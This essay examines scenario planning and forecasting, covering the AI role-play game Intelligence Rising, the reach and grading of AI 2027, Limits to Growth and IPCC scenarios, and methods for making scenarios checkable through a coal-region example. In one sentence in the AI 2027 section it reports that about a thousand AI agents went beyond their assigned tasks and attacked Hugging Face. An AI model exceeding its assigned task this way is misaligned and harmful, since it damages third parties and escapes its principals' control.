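In a role-play, participants play the people whose decisions matter. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox presented a role-play game about AI, meant both to train AI developers and policy professionals and to explore possible futures. They later named it Intelligence Rising.

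The game usually has four teams, representing governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. In each turn, a team assigns its talent to research, which unlocks new AI products. It also takes a few other actions, such as spending money or diplomatic influence, some of them in secret. A facilitator decides the results. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a game takes four to five hours. The designers have a version of about three hours, but Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios that their attempts to shorten the game don't work. The designers also find in-person games more instructive than the online version. In *Intelligence Rising*, CSER, the Cambridge research centre where the project began, lists five versions for different audiences, including an educational board game.

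*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what facilitators noticed in 43 games over four years. Races between the teams were destabilising. Players often reached international agreements, but these were fragile. Computer security mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

These are the impressions of people who ran their own game, and the facilitator's rulings affect the results. A facilitator who believes that racing makes accidents likely will rule that teams that race have accidents. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge biases in how they recruited players and ran the games. The 43 games are therefore better evidence about how players behave than about how dangerous a real AI race would be. They suggest, for example, that people playing a government will sign an agreement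 and then suspect the others of cheating. Giving the same starting position to two facilitators with opposite views would be a useful check.

The coal region could run a simpler version in an afternoon. The organiser gives each player a page of facts, some of them private, and a role other than their own. The council's treasurer plays the owner and is the only one who knows that the supply contract ends in 2037. In 2036 the stations begin to lose money, and the treasurer has to decide whether to tell anyone. If the treasurer stays silent because a warning would send the best engineers looking for other jobs, they learn why the real owner might do the same. The group should keep at least an hour at the end to discuss which results came from the players and which from the facilitator.

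### How far AI 2027 travelled

*AI 2027* has reached more of the public than any other recent scenario. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) write that millions of people read it, including the American vice president, JD Vance. They were introducing an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo.

On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo testified before the Senate subcommittee responsible for disaster management. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he put the chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent. He asked for AI companies to be much more open about what happens inside them and to use less of their computing power on AI research and development, for instance 10 percent instead of the roughly half that he said OpenAI and Anthropic use now.

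These facts don't prove that the scenario had any influence. A vice president who has read a scenario may have rejected it, forgotten it or already agreed with it. The subcommittee wanted to hear from Kokotajlo, but it may have invited him because he is a former OpenAI employee who resigned partly because he had lost confidence in the company. His opening statement didn't mention *AI 2027*. His main example was a real event in which about a thousand AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

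None of this documents a change in policy. Stronger evidence would be a bill or official memo that uses the scenario's reasoning, and some sign that its writers had previously planned something else. Kokotajlo himself says the change he wants hasn't happened. He told the senators that the heads of leading AI companies had agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" but had not yet done so in any meaningful way. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the follow-up that sets out what governments should do, puts the chance that something like its plan happens at 5 to 20 percent.

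### Advocacy presented as analysis

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* hoping to start a broad conversation about how to reach a good future. They found most claims about the future frustratingly vague, so they described one future in concrete detail to give people something to argue with. They also planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes to the best alternative scenarios. Critics can object that a vivid story persuades people of a policy while looking like research. Kokotajlo and colleagues answer that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they aimed for accuracy.

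Critics of AI 2027 say that readers do not treat its story as one possibility among many. The physicist who writes as titotal objected less to the rough model than to people making serious life decisions because of it. The title also puts a single year in headlines. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the team added a note "to prevent misunderstandings". It explained that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

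The team has good reasons for being concrete, because nobody can refute a vague warning. Wanting action doesn't discredit a forecast, any more than recommending treatment discredits a doctor's prediction that a patient will have a heart attack. The team was right to publish its forecast and its recommendation separately, but the note about dates should have been at the top from the first day.

Mont Fleur was advocacy too, with unflattering scenario names such as "Ostrich" steering readers toward the preferred future. But it was more than one side's campaign, because a PAC economist and a manager from the Chamber of Mines had both put their names to it. Readers can't get that reassurance from a scenario whose authors all want the same policy, however careful those authors are.

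### Who is in the room

The choice of participants largely determines which futures the scenarios describe. Kahane regrets that Mont Fleur did not include the Inkatha Freedom Party, an important dissenter in South African politics. The published list of participants has 25 names, including Kahane and an administrator. Seven worked at or for the University of the Western Cape, four were ANC officials and two worked for the German foundation that helped pay for the project. None is listed as holding office in the National Party, although the Ostrich scenario was aimed mainly at its government.

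Inviting everyone doesn't solve this, because, as Avin points out, a group can become too large and its subject too broad to manage. Avin also observes that when governments consult experts, the results depend on who takes part, and the exercises tend to avoid the subjects on which experts disagree most. An organiser can partly make up for absences by sending the drafts to people who were left out and publishing their objections, or by asking them to write a story of their own.

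### When one story crowds out the others

Avin warns that a very popular story can keep more nuanced ones from getting attention, and that people tend to discuss AI's future as either paradise or catastrophe. A vivid plot also makes its ending seem more likely. Prizes for rival scenarios are a sensible response, but they can't give the winning scenario millions of readers.

Publishing a single story is defensible because many people had never discussed the subject at all, but this doesn't justify basing a meeting on that story alone. An organiser who uses *AI 2027* with officials could pair it with a scenario in which progress stalls, such as one from the GO-Science set, and give both equal time.

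Using several sources helps less if their authors all know one another. Sarma and colleagues, at RAND, warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they can make the same mistakes. For their own report, they got feedback from both Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of fast timelines, which was a good way to deal with the problem.

### Stories that change what happens

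A published scenario can help cause the events it describes. RAND's example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace. The semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for its joint plans, and each company knew it would fall behind if it failed to keep pace with the law. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

A story can also prevent what it describes, and the same story may do either, depending on who believes it. Suppose the coal region has a 10 percent chance of a sudden closure, and the council publishes its story. There is a 30 percent chance that banks take fright and charge the owner more for loans, which raises the risk to 25 percent. There is a 40 percent chance that the government promises money to keep the stations in reserve, which lowers it to 2 percent. Otherwise nothing changes. The new risk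 is

0.3 × 25 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 11.3 percent.

The overall risk has hardly changed, although publication makes a large difference in seven out of ten cases. The council could improve the odds by showing the story to the government first and agreeing on the reserve payment before the banks read it.

*AI 2027* has the same ambiguity. Its account of Chinese spies and an American company racing ahead could convince officials in both countries that they must hurry, or that they need an agreement. We can't tell from the number of readers which effect is stronger. Before publishing, authors can ask what each important reader would do if they believed the story, and rewrite the parts that would lead a reader to make the disaster more likely.

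A successful warning is also hard to judge afterwards. If governments slow AI down and no catastrophe follows, supporters will say the scenario helped and critics will say it was wrong. Authors can make this dispute easier to settle by stating in advance the condition their warning depends on, such as "if no government limits AI research before 2028", and the action they would accept as having changed the outcome.

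### What an organiser should disclose

RAND's researchers want forecasters to be clearer about funding and institutional ties, and they give an example of the harm that secrecy does. OpenAI paid for a mathematics test for AI called FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its own model's result. An organiser of a scenario exercise should tell participants the following before they agree to take part, and repeat it in anything published afterwards:

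- who is paying, and whether the funder helped to choose the participants or edit the stories
- what policy the organisers favour, if any
- who took part, who selected them, and who declined or received no invitation
- which stories the group dropped, and why
- whether each story is a forecast, a possibility or a recommendation, and how likely its authors think it is if they have a view
- which events a facilitator decided or a writer invented to keep the plot moving
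- how much of the text a language model wrote, as RAND did for its own report

Participants also need to know whether anyone will quote them by name. If they don't know, a union official might talk freely about the stations closing in 2038 and later find those words quoted in the owner's next pay offer.

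## Checking scenarios against what happened

In 2060, someone can compare the coal region's scenarios with what happened there. The right method depends on whether the planner wrote a single path, a set of futures or a plan for reaching a goal.

### What a grader can score

A single path contains claims about events and their timing. In the path to the closure of 2038, the government drops its closing date by 2031 and stored solar power becomes cheaper than coal power by 2035. A grader can mark each claim right or wrong, then score the timing separately. Suppose that in the path, stored solar power reaches 10 percent of the country's electricity in 2035, nine years after the start, but the country actually takes twelve years to get there. Events have then moved at 9/12, or 75 percent, of the path's pace. A path can have the right events in the right order but place them years too early or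 too late, so a grader should report both scores.

For a set of scenarios, the grader asks whether it contained what happened and how wide it had to be to do so. If the planners gave a range with a probability, the interval score combines the two, and lower is better:

score = (U − L) + (2/α) × M

Here L and U are the ends of the range, α is the chance the planner gave to an outcome outside it, and M is the distance by which the outcome missed the range. Suppose the planner is 80 percent sure that the region will have between 200,000 and 280,000 people in 2060, and it turns out to have 190,000. Her score is 80,000 + 10 × 10,000 = 180,000. A range from 100,000 to 350,000 would have contained the outcome but scored 250,000, which is worse.

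Most sets of scenarios come without probabilities, so a grader can only report whether they included what happened and how wide a range they covered. Shell's scenarios of January 1973 did not include the actual oil price, which was about twice their highest. The program Polyscene did better in its test on past wars. It picked five of 15 pairs of countries, and those five included all three pairs that fought.

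A grader can check only the assumptions of a normative scenario, since the scenario isn't wrong just because people did something else. The council's plan for new factories assumed that a grid connection takes eight years. If the grid company builds one in four years, the plan's deadlines were wrong. Likewise, *AI 2040* wouldn't be wrong just because the United States and China never signed a deal, but it would count against it if inspectors could find only 80 percent of the world's AI chips instead of the 98.5 percent it assumes.

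### Whether accuracy is the right test

Many practitioners object to checking scenarios against what happened because scenarios are meant to prepare people, not to come true. Herrington writes in *Update to limits to growth* that the computer runs in *The Limits to Growth* were "not meant to produce point predictions" but to help people understand how systems behave.

The objection is fair for the details of an exploratory scenario, but not for its causal claims. A council that spends money because of a scenario is relying on the scenario's account of why things happen, and that account can be wrong. If storage becomes cheap and the coal stations stay profitable for ten years, the planner misunderstood why stations close, even though she never predicted that storage would become cheap.

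Some writers also ask for the test, as Kokotajlo and colleagues did by making accuracy the goal of *AI 2027*.

### The Limits to Growth after fifty years

No scenario study has had its numbers checked for longer than *The Limits to Growth*. The turning points in all its graphs come after 2000, but critics used to dismiss the book by wrongly claiming it had predicted that resources would run out by 1990.

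Graham Turner compared three of the book's twelve runs with world data in 2008, 2012 and 2014. The best match each time was "business as usual", which ends in collapse. Herrington repeated the exercise with the data available in 2019, using ten variables and four runs from a 2004 version of the model:

| Run | Assumptions | How growth ends |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical averages continue | Collapse, as resources run out |
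| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse, from pollution |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | Decline without collapse, as technology becomes costly |
| Stabilised world | The same, plus new values and policies from 2002 | Population and welfare level off |

For each variable, Herrington compared the latest value and its recent rate of change with the model's. She also calculated the average error over the whole period, relative to the size of the thing measured:

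error = √(mean of (model − data)²) / mean of data

A run counted as the best fit for a variable only if it was closer to the data than the other runs and within 20 percent on the value, 50 percent on the rate of change and 20 percent on the average error. Business as usual 2 and comprehensive technology did best, ahead of the scenario that had fit best in Turner's comparison, and the stabilised world did worst.

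In both best-fitting runs, growth in industry, food and welfare stops within about a decade of 2020. Only one of them ends in collapse, so half a century of data was not enough to answer the question that made the book famous, which is whether growth would end in collapse.

The runs hardly diverge before the turning point. The stabilised world run can't differ from the comprehensive technology run until the stabilised world's policies begin in 2002, and doubling the resources makes little difference while resources are still plentiful. Herrington reports that the four runs separate much more after 2020. She had to scale some of the data to match the model in 1990, so for those variables the comparison tests only the years after 1990.

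In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) tried to improve the model's fit rather than only measure it. Their program adjusted up to 35 of the model's parameters, one at a time, and kept each change that reduced the error. The total error fell by 18 percent, from 0.332 for business as usual to 0.272. The fit improved a great deal for industrial output and pollution but got slightly worse for food and resources, and the error for human welfare doubled. The adjusted model still collapses, but most of its peaks are higher and come a few years later.

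This is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because Nebel and colleagues tuned the model on all the data they had, leaving none to test it on. They could have tuned it on the years up to 2000 and tested its predictions for the next twenty. Business as usual also fits the data slightly better than business as usual 2 on their error measure, the reverse of Herrington's ranking. They suggest that Turner and Herrington disagreed partly because the two used different versions of the model and slightly different measures.

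The next fifteen years will be a much better test. If industrial output per person is still rising in 2040, both of Herrington's best-fitting runs will have been wrong.

### The IPCC's emissions scenarios after twenty-five years

When used as evidence, the IPCC's scenarios from 2000 have the same weakness. The table compares emissions in the six scenarios that the IPCC chose as illustrations with actual world emissions. The figures cover fossil fuels and industry and are in billions of tonnes of carbon.

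| Year | Lowest scenario | Highest scenario | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 8.0 | 9.7 | about 9.1 |
| 2020 | 9.0 | 12.1 | about 9.5 |
| 2100 | about 4 | about 30 | |

Emissions were within the range of the six scenarios in both 2010 and 2020, but someone who asked which scenario the world was following would have got opposite answers in those years. In 2007 Michael Raupach and colleagues reported that emissions since 2000 had grown faster than in the most fossil-intensive scenario. Emissions were higher than in five of the six scenarios in 2010, but lower than in five of the six in 2020. The pandemic explains part of the drop, but 2019 emissions, about 10 billion tonnes, were already in the lower half of the range for 2020.

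A scenario's early emissions rank is a poor guide to its rank at the end of the century. The scenario with the highest emissions in 2020 ends the century with less than half the emissions of the scenario that is highest in 2100.

A fair grader also has to check whether the scenarios' condition held. The IPCC's writers assumed that governments would adopt no new policies to limit climate change. Governments did adopt some, so emissions below those in the scenarios would not by themselves show that the scenarios were wrong. Grading them properly would require an estimate of what emissions would have been without those policies, which is itself a kind of scenario.

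### How fast AI 2027 is coming true

*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it gives dates and figures for the near future. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, published its first review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in February 2026. The project concluded that most of the story's qualitative predictions were on schedule and that progress on the measurable ones was at about 65 percent of the story's pace.

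For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the story, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached it in October. The rise took about six months instead of less than three, so OpenAI's value grew at a little under half the story's pace. But its revenue was ahead of the story, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

The overall figure depends on how one averages such results:

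| Method | Pace |
|---|---|
| Averages over categories of prediction | 58–66% |
| Mean of single predictions | 75% |
| Median of single predictions | 84% |

Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where the world was mostly on schedule. If all seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have had to average only 53 percent for the overall mean to be 75 percent. If computing power counted for a fifth of the total instead of nearly half, the same results would give 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 53 = 62 percent.

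The team preferred the averages taken over categories because it is less unsure about how much computing power companies will have than about what they can do with it. That is a good reason, and the choice produced the less flattering figure. But readers could be certain that the results had not influenced the choice only if the team had published its weights with the scenario.

Single predictions can be just as slippery. The scenario has AI scoring 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which it repairs real faults in software. The review and *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), a check by an outsider, used different starting scores, and a reader of the outsider's post suggested a third:

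| Starting score | Score in summer 2025 | Share of the predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 74.5% | 19% |
| 65% | 75% | 50% |
| 70.3%, counting several parallel attempts | 80.2% | 67% |

The arithmetic was correct, but the scenario did not specify its starting point, whether parallel attempts counted, or what "mid-2025" meant. A co-author replied that "mid-2025" meant the end of August and admitted that the team had never made this clear.

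The lowest score in the review, 17 percent, was for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the companies' own research. The newsletter Second Thoughts took this as a sign that the most important part of the forecast was far behind. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that they had since lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of the story. An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose uplift rises from 1.30 to 1.60 in the story and from 1.05 to 1.35 in reality. The gain is the same, but a grader who measures from the story's starting point finds only 0.05 of the predicted 0.30, or 17 percent. The low score still reflects a real error, because the authors misjudged uplift at the time of writing, but it doesn't mean that progress was six times slower than predicted.

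### The August review

Six months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated that events were moving at about 70 to 90 percent of the story's speed. AI progress may have sped up, but the team had also changed the list of predictions it scored. It removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, where progress had been slow, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025, which had mostly been on time. It also began to score uplift inside the companies separately from uplift for the public. Because of these changes, the difference between the two reviews' figures doesn't show how much progress sped up.

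The team's biggest numerical error was in its forecast of how much the public would care about AI. Concern had not risen in the survey it had chosen as its measure. The team wondered whether it should have picked a better measure, and one member later suggested that it should perhaps have left the category out, since public attention doesn't make AI improve faster. That is true, and would have been a good reason to exclude the category in 2025, but excluding it after a bad result inflates the score.

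Some of the scenario's events had also not happened. In the scenario, China's government merges its companies' AI work into one national project in mid-2026, but the team found no sign of this.

### Graders from outside

Outsiders have sometimes graded the AI 2027 scenario more generously than its own team has, even though forecasters have an obvious reason to be generous to themselves. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded in the autumn of 2025 that the world was about a month behind the scenario, with every prediction for August essentially fulfilled by the end of September. Yet by the team's own account, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was still 81 percent at the end of the year, below the 85 percent predicted for August.

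An earlier tracker reported "100% accuracy". *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* points out that the predictions the tracker had marked were obvious, very general or already true when the scenario appeared. One of them was that the better AI agents are expensive.

A more careful independent tracker followed 53 predictions. In 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. Its author combined the first three groups and reported 27 out of 53, or 51 percent. From the same evidence, someone else could report 26 percent by counting only confirmed predictions, or 87 percent (27 out of 31) by leaving out the "emerging" and untestable ones. The author also found that dangers had arrived sooner than the general abilities that were supposed to produce them. The main example is Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview,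 which found thousands of unknown security flaws about a year before an AI in the story has such skills.

The forecasting company FutureSearch compared the plot of *AI 2027*, rather than its numbers, with real events. Its staff had contributed to the original timelines forecast, where they were the most cautious group. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) lists many parallels, among them Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. In the story, the leading company keeps a dangerous model to itself.

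Other parallels are looser. In the scenario, the leading company sidelines or fires "AI safety sympathizers" in May 2027. FutureSearch compares this with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label the whole of Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which a judge later blocked. Both events involve safety and suspicion, but few people in 2025 would have said that such a decision would fulfil the prediction. FutureSearch admits that it can't measure how many details of a story were right. Although its review calls the parallels unnerving, it moved its own median date for a superhuman coder only one year earlier, from 2032 to 2031.

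Comparing a scenario with rival forecasts avoids some of these problems, because a year that is hard to predict is hard for every forecaster. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts of the past 18 months. Most of the others predicted slower progress than occurred. Even AI 2027 underestimated revenue. In its story, the largest company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But Todd takes the overall figure for AI 2027, 70 to 90 percent, from the authors' own review, so the ranking does not independently confirm that review.

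### From behind schedule to ahead of it

In November 2026 the verdict appeared to reverse. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4 percent in even their most aggressive model. All of them now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

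This was a serious miss for their August model, as the authors said. It is less clear that the estimate vindicates the scenario. It covers one company and one quantity, while the earlier reviews averaged many. METR would not have been surprised by any total speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and near the bottom of that range the five-month lead would shrink or disappear. Others also can't check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

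In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, and worries that some people are overreacting. A single new measurement should change a forecast less than a trend across several, especially when the people who took the measurement describe it as very uncertain.

### What 2026 Looks Like

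Many readers trusted AI 2027 because of an earlier success. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. His later co-authors credit him with foreseeing chatbots, models that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million and sweeping American limits on chip exports. Few people expected all of these in 2021.

The story also got some things wrong. In it, AI matches expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero was already among the top 10 percent of players in an online league in 2022. Kokotajlo has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared.

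The record is good evidence that Kokotajlo understood where the technology was heading. It is weaker evidence for the method, because people remember this essay for having turned out well. A fair test would grade every detailed AI scenario from 2021, including the forgotten ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the scenario's co-authors, says the team has "no illusions that we'll get as lucky as last time".

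The essay also doesn't cover the part of AI 2027 that people argue about most. Kokotajlo had meant to continue the story until AI surpassed humans, but he says in *AI 2027 what superintelligence looks like* that he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. His success up to that point is weak evidence about what happens after it.

### Easy predictions and hard ones

The AI 2027 team admits that one passage in the scenario, on how companies train models to follow written rules, was "an easy one" because it was already true at publication. Simply counting correct predictions gives such a passage as much weight as a correct date for a breakthrough.

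A better way to weigh a prediction is to divide its probability under the story by its probability under the main rival account, for example that AI will go on improving gradually. A prediction that is 90 percent likely under the story and 85 percent likely under the rival has a ratio of 1.06. Ten such predictions, if independent and all correct, multiply the odds in favour of the story by only 1.8. A single correct prediction that was 60 percent likely under the story and 20 percent likely under the rival multiplies them by 3.

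Second Thoughts argues that the two views of AI hardly diverge until AI is very powerful. If so, most of AI 2027's correct predictions so far have likelihood ratios close to 1, as do those of *The Limits to Growth* for the years before its turning point. Lifland replied that useful evidence will appear earlier, though people will have to look for it and interpret it carefully. The best early evidence is probably how much AI speeds up its own development, so the secrecy around METR's evidence is especially unfortunate.

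### Writing a scenario that people can check

The coal region's planner can avoid most of these disputes with an afternoon's work before she publishes.

1. She keeps a dated copy that nobody can alter, and marks which sentences are predictions and which are there only to carry the plot.
2. For each prediction, she writes down the measure, its source, its present value and an exact date. "Solar power with storage takes off in the mid-2030s" becomes "official statistics for 2035 show at least 10 percent of electricity from stored solar power".
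3. She states any condition. If the prediction assumes that the government sets no closing date, a law that sets one makes it void, and the grader counts it as neither a hit nor a miss.
4. She gives each prediction a probability, and asks someone who doubts the story to do the same. Those on which the two agree will say little about who is right.
5. She fixes the weights and the rules for doubtful cases. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own forecasts, has had 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It scores 48 percent if partial hits count for nothing and 57 percent if they count for half.
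6. She names two graders who had no part in the writing, at least one of them a sceptic. They grade separately and publish their disagreements.
7. She sets the review dates now, for instance every five years from 2031. Each review covers the whole original list, and new measures go into a separate score.

The graders should also record why each prediction came true or failed. If a fire closes the power stations in 2038, the planner got the date right, but the council has learned nothing about whether cheap storage closes coal stations.
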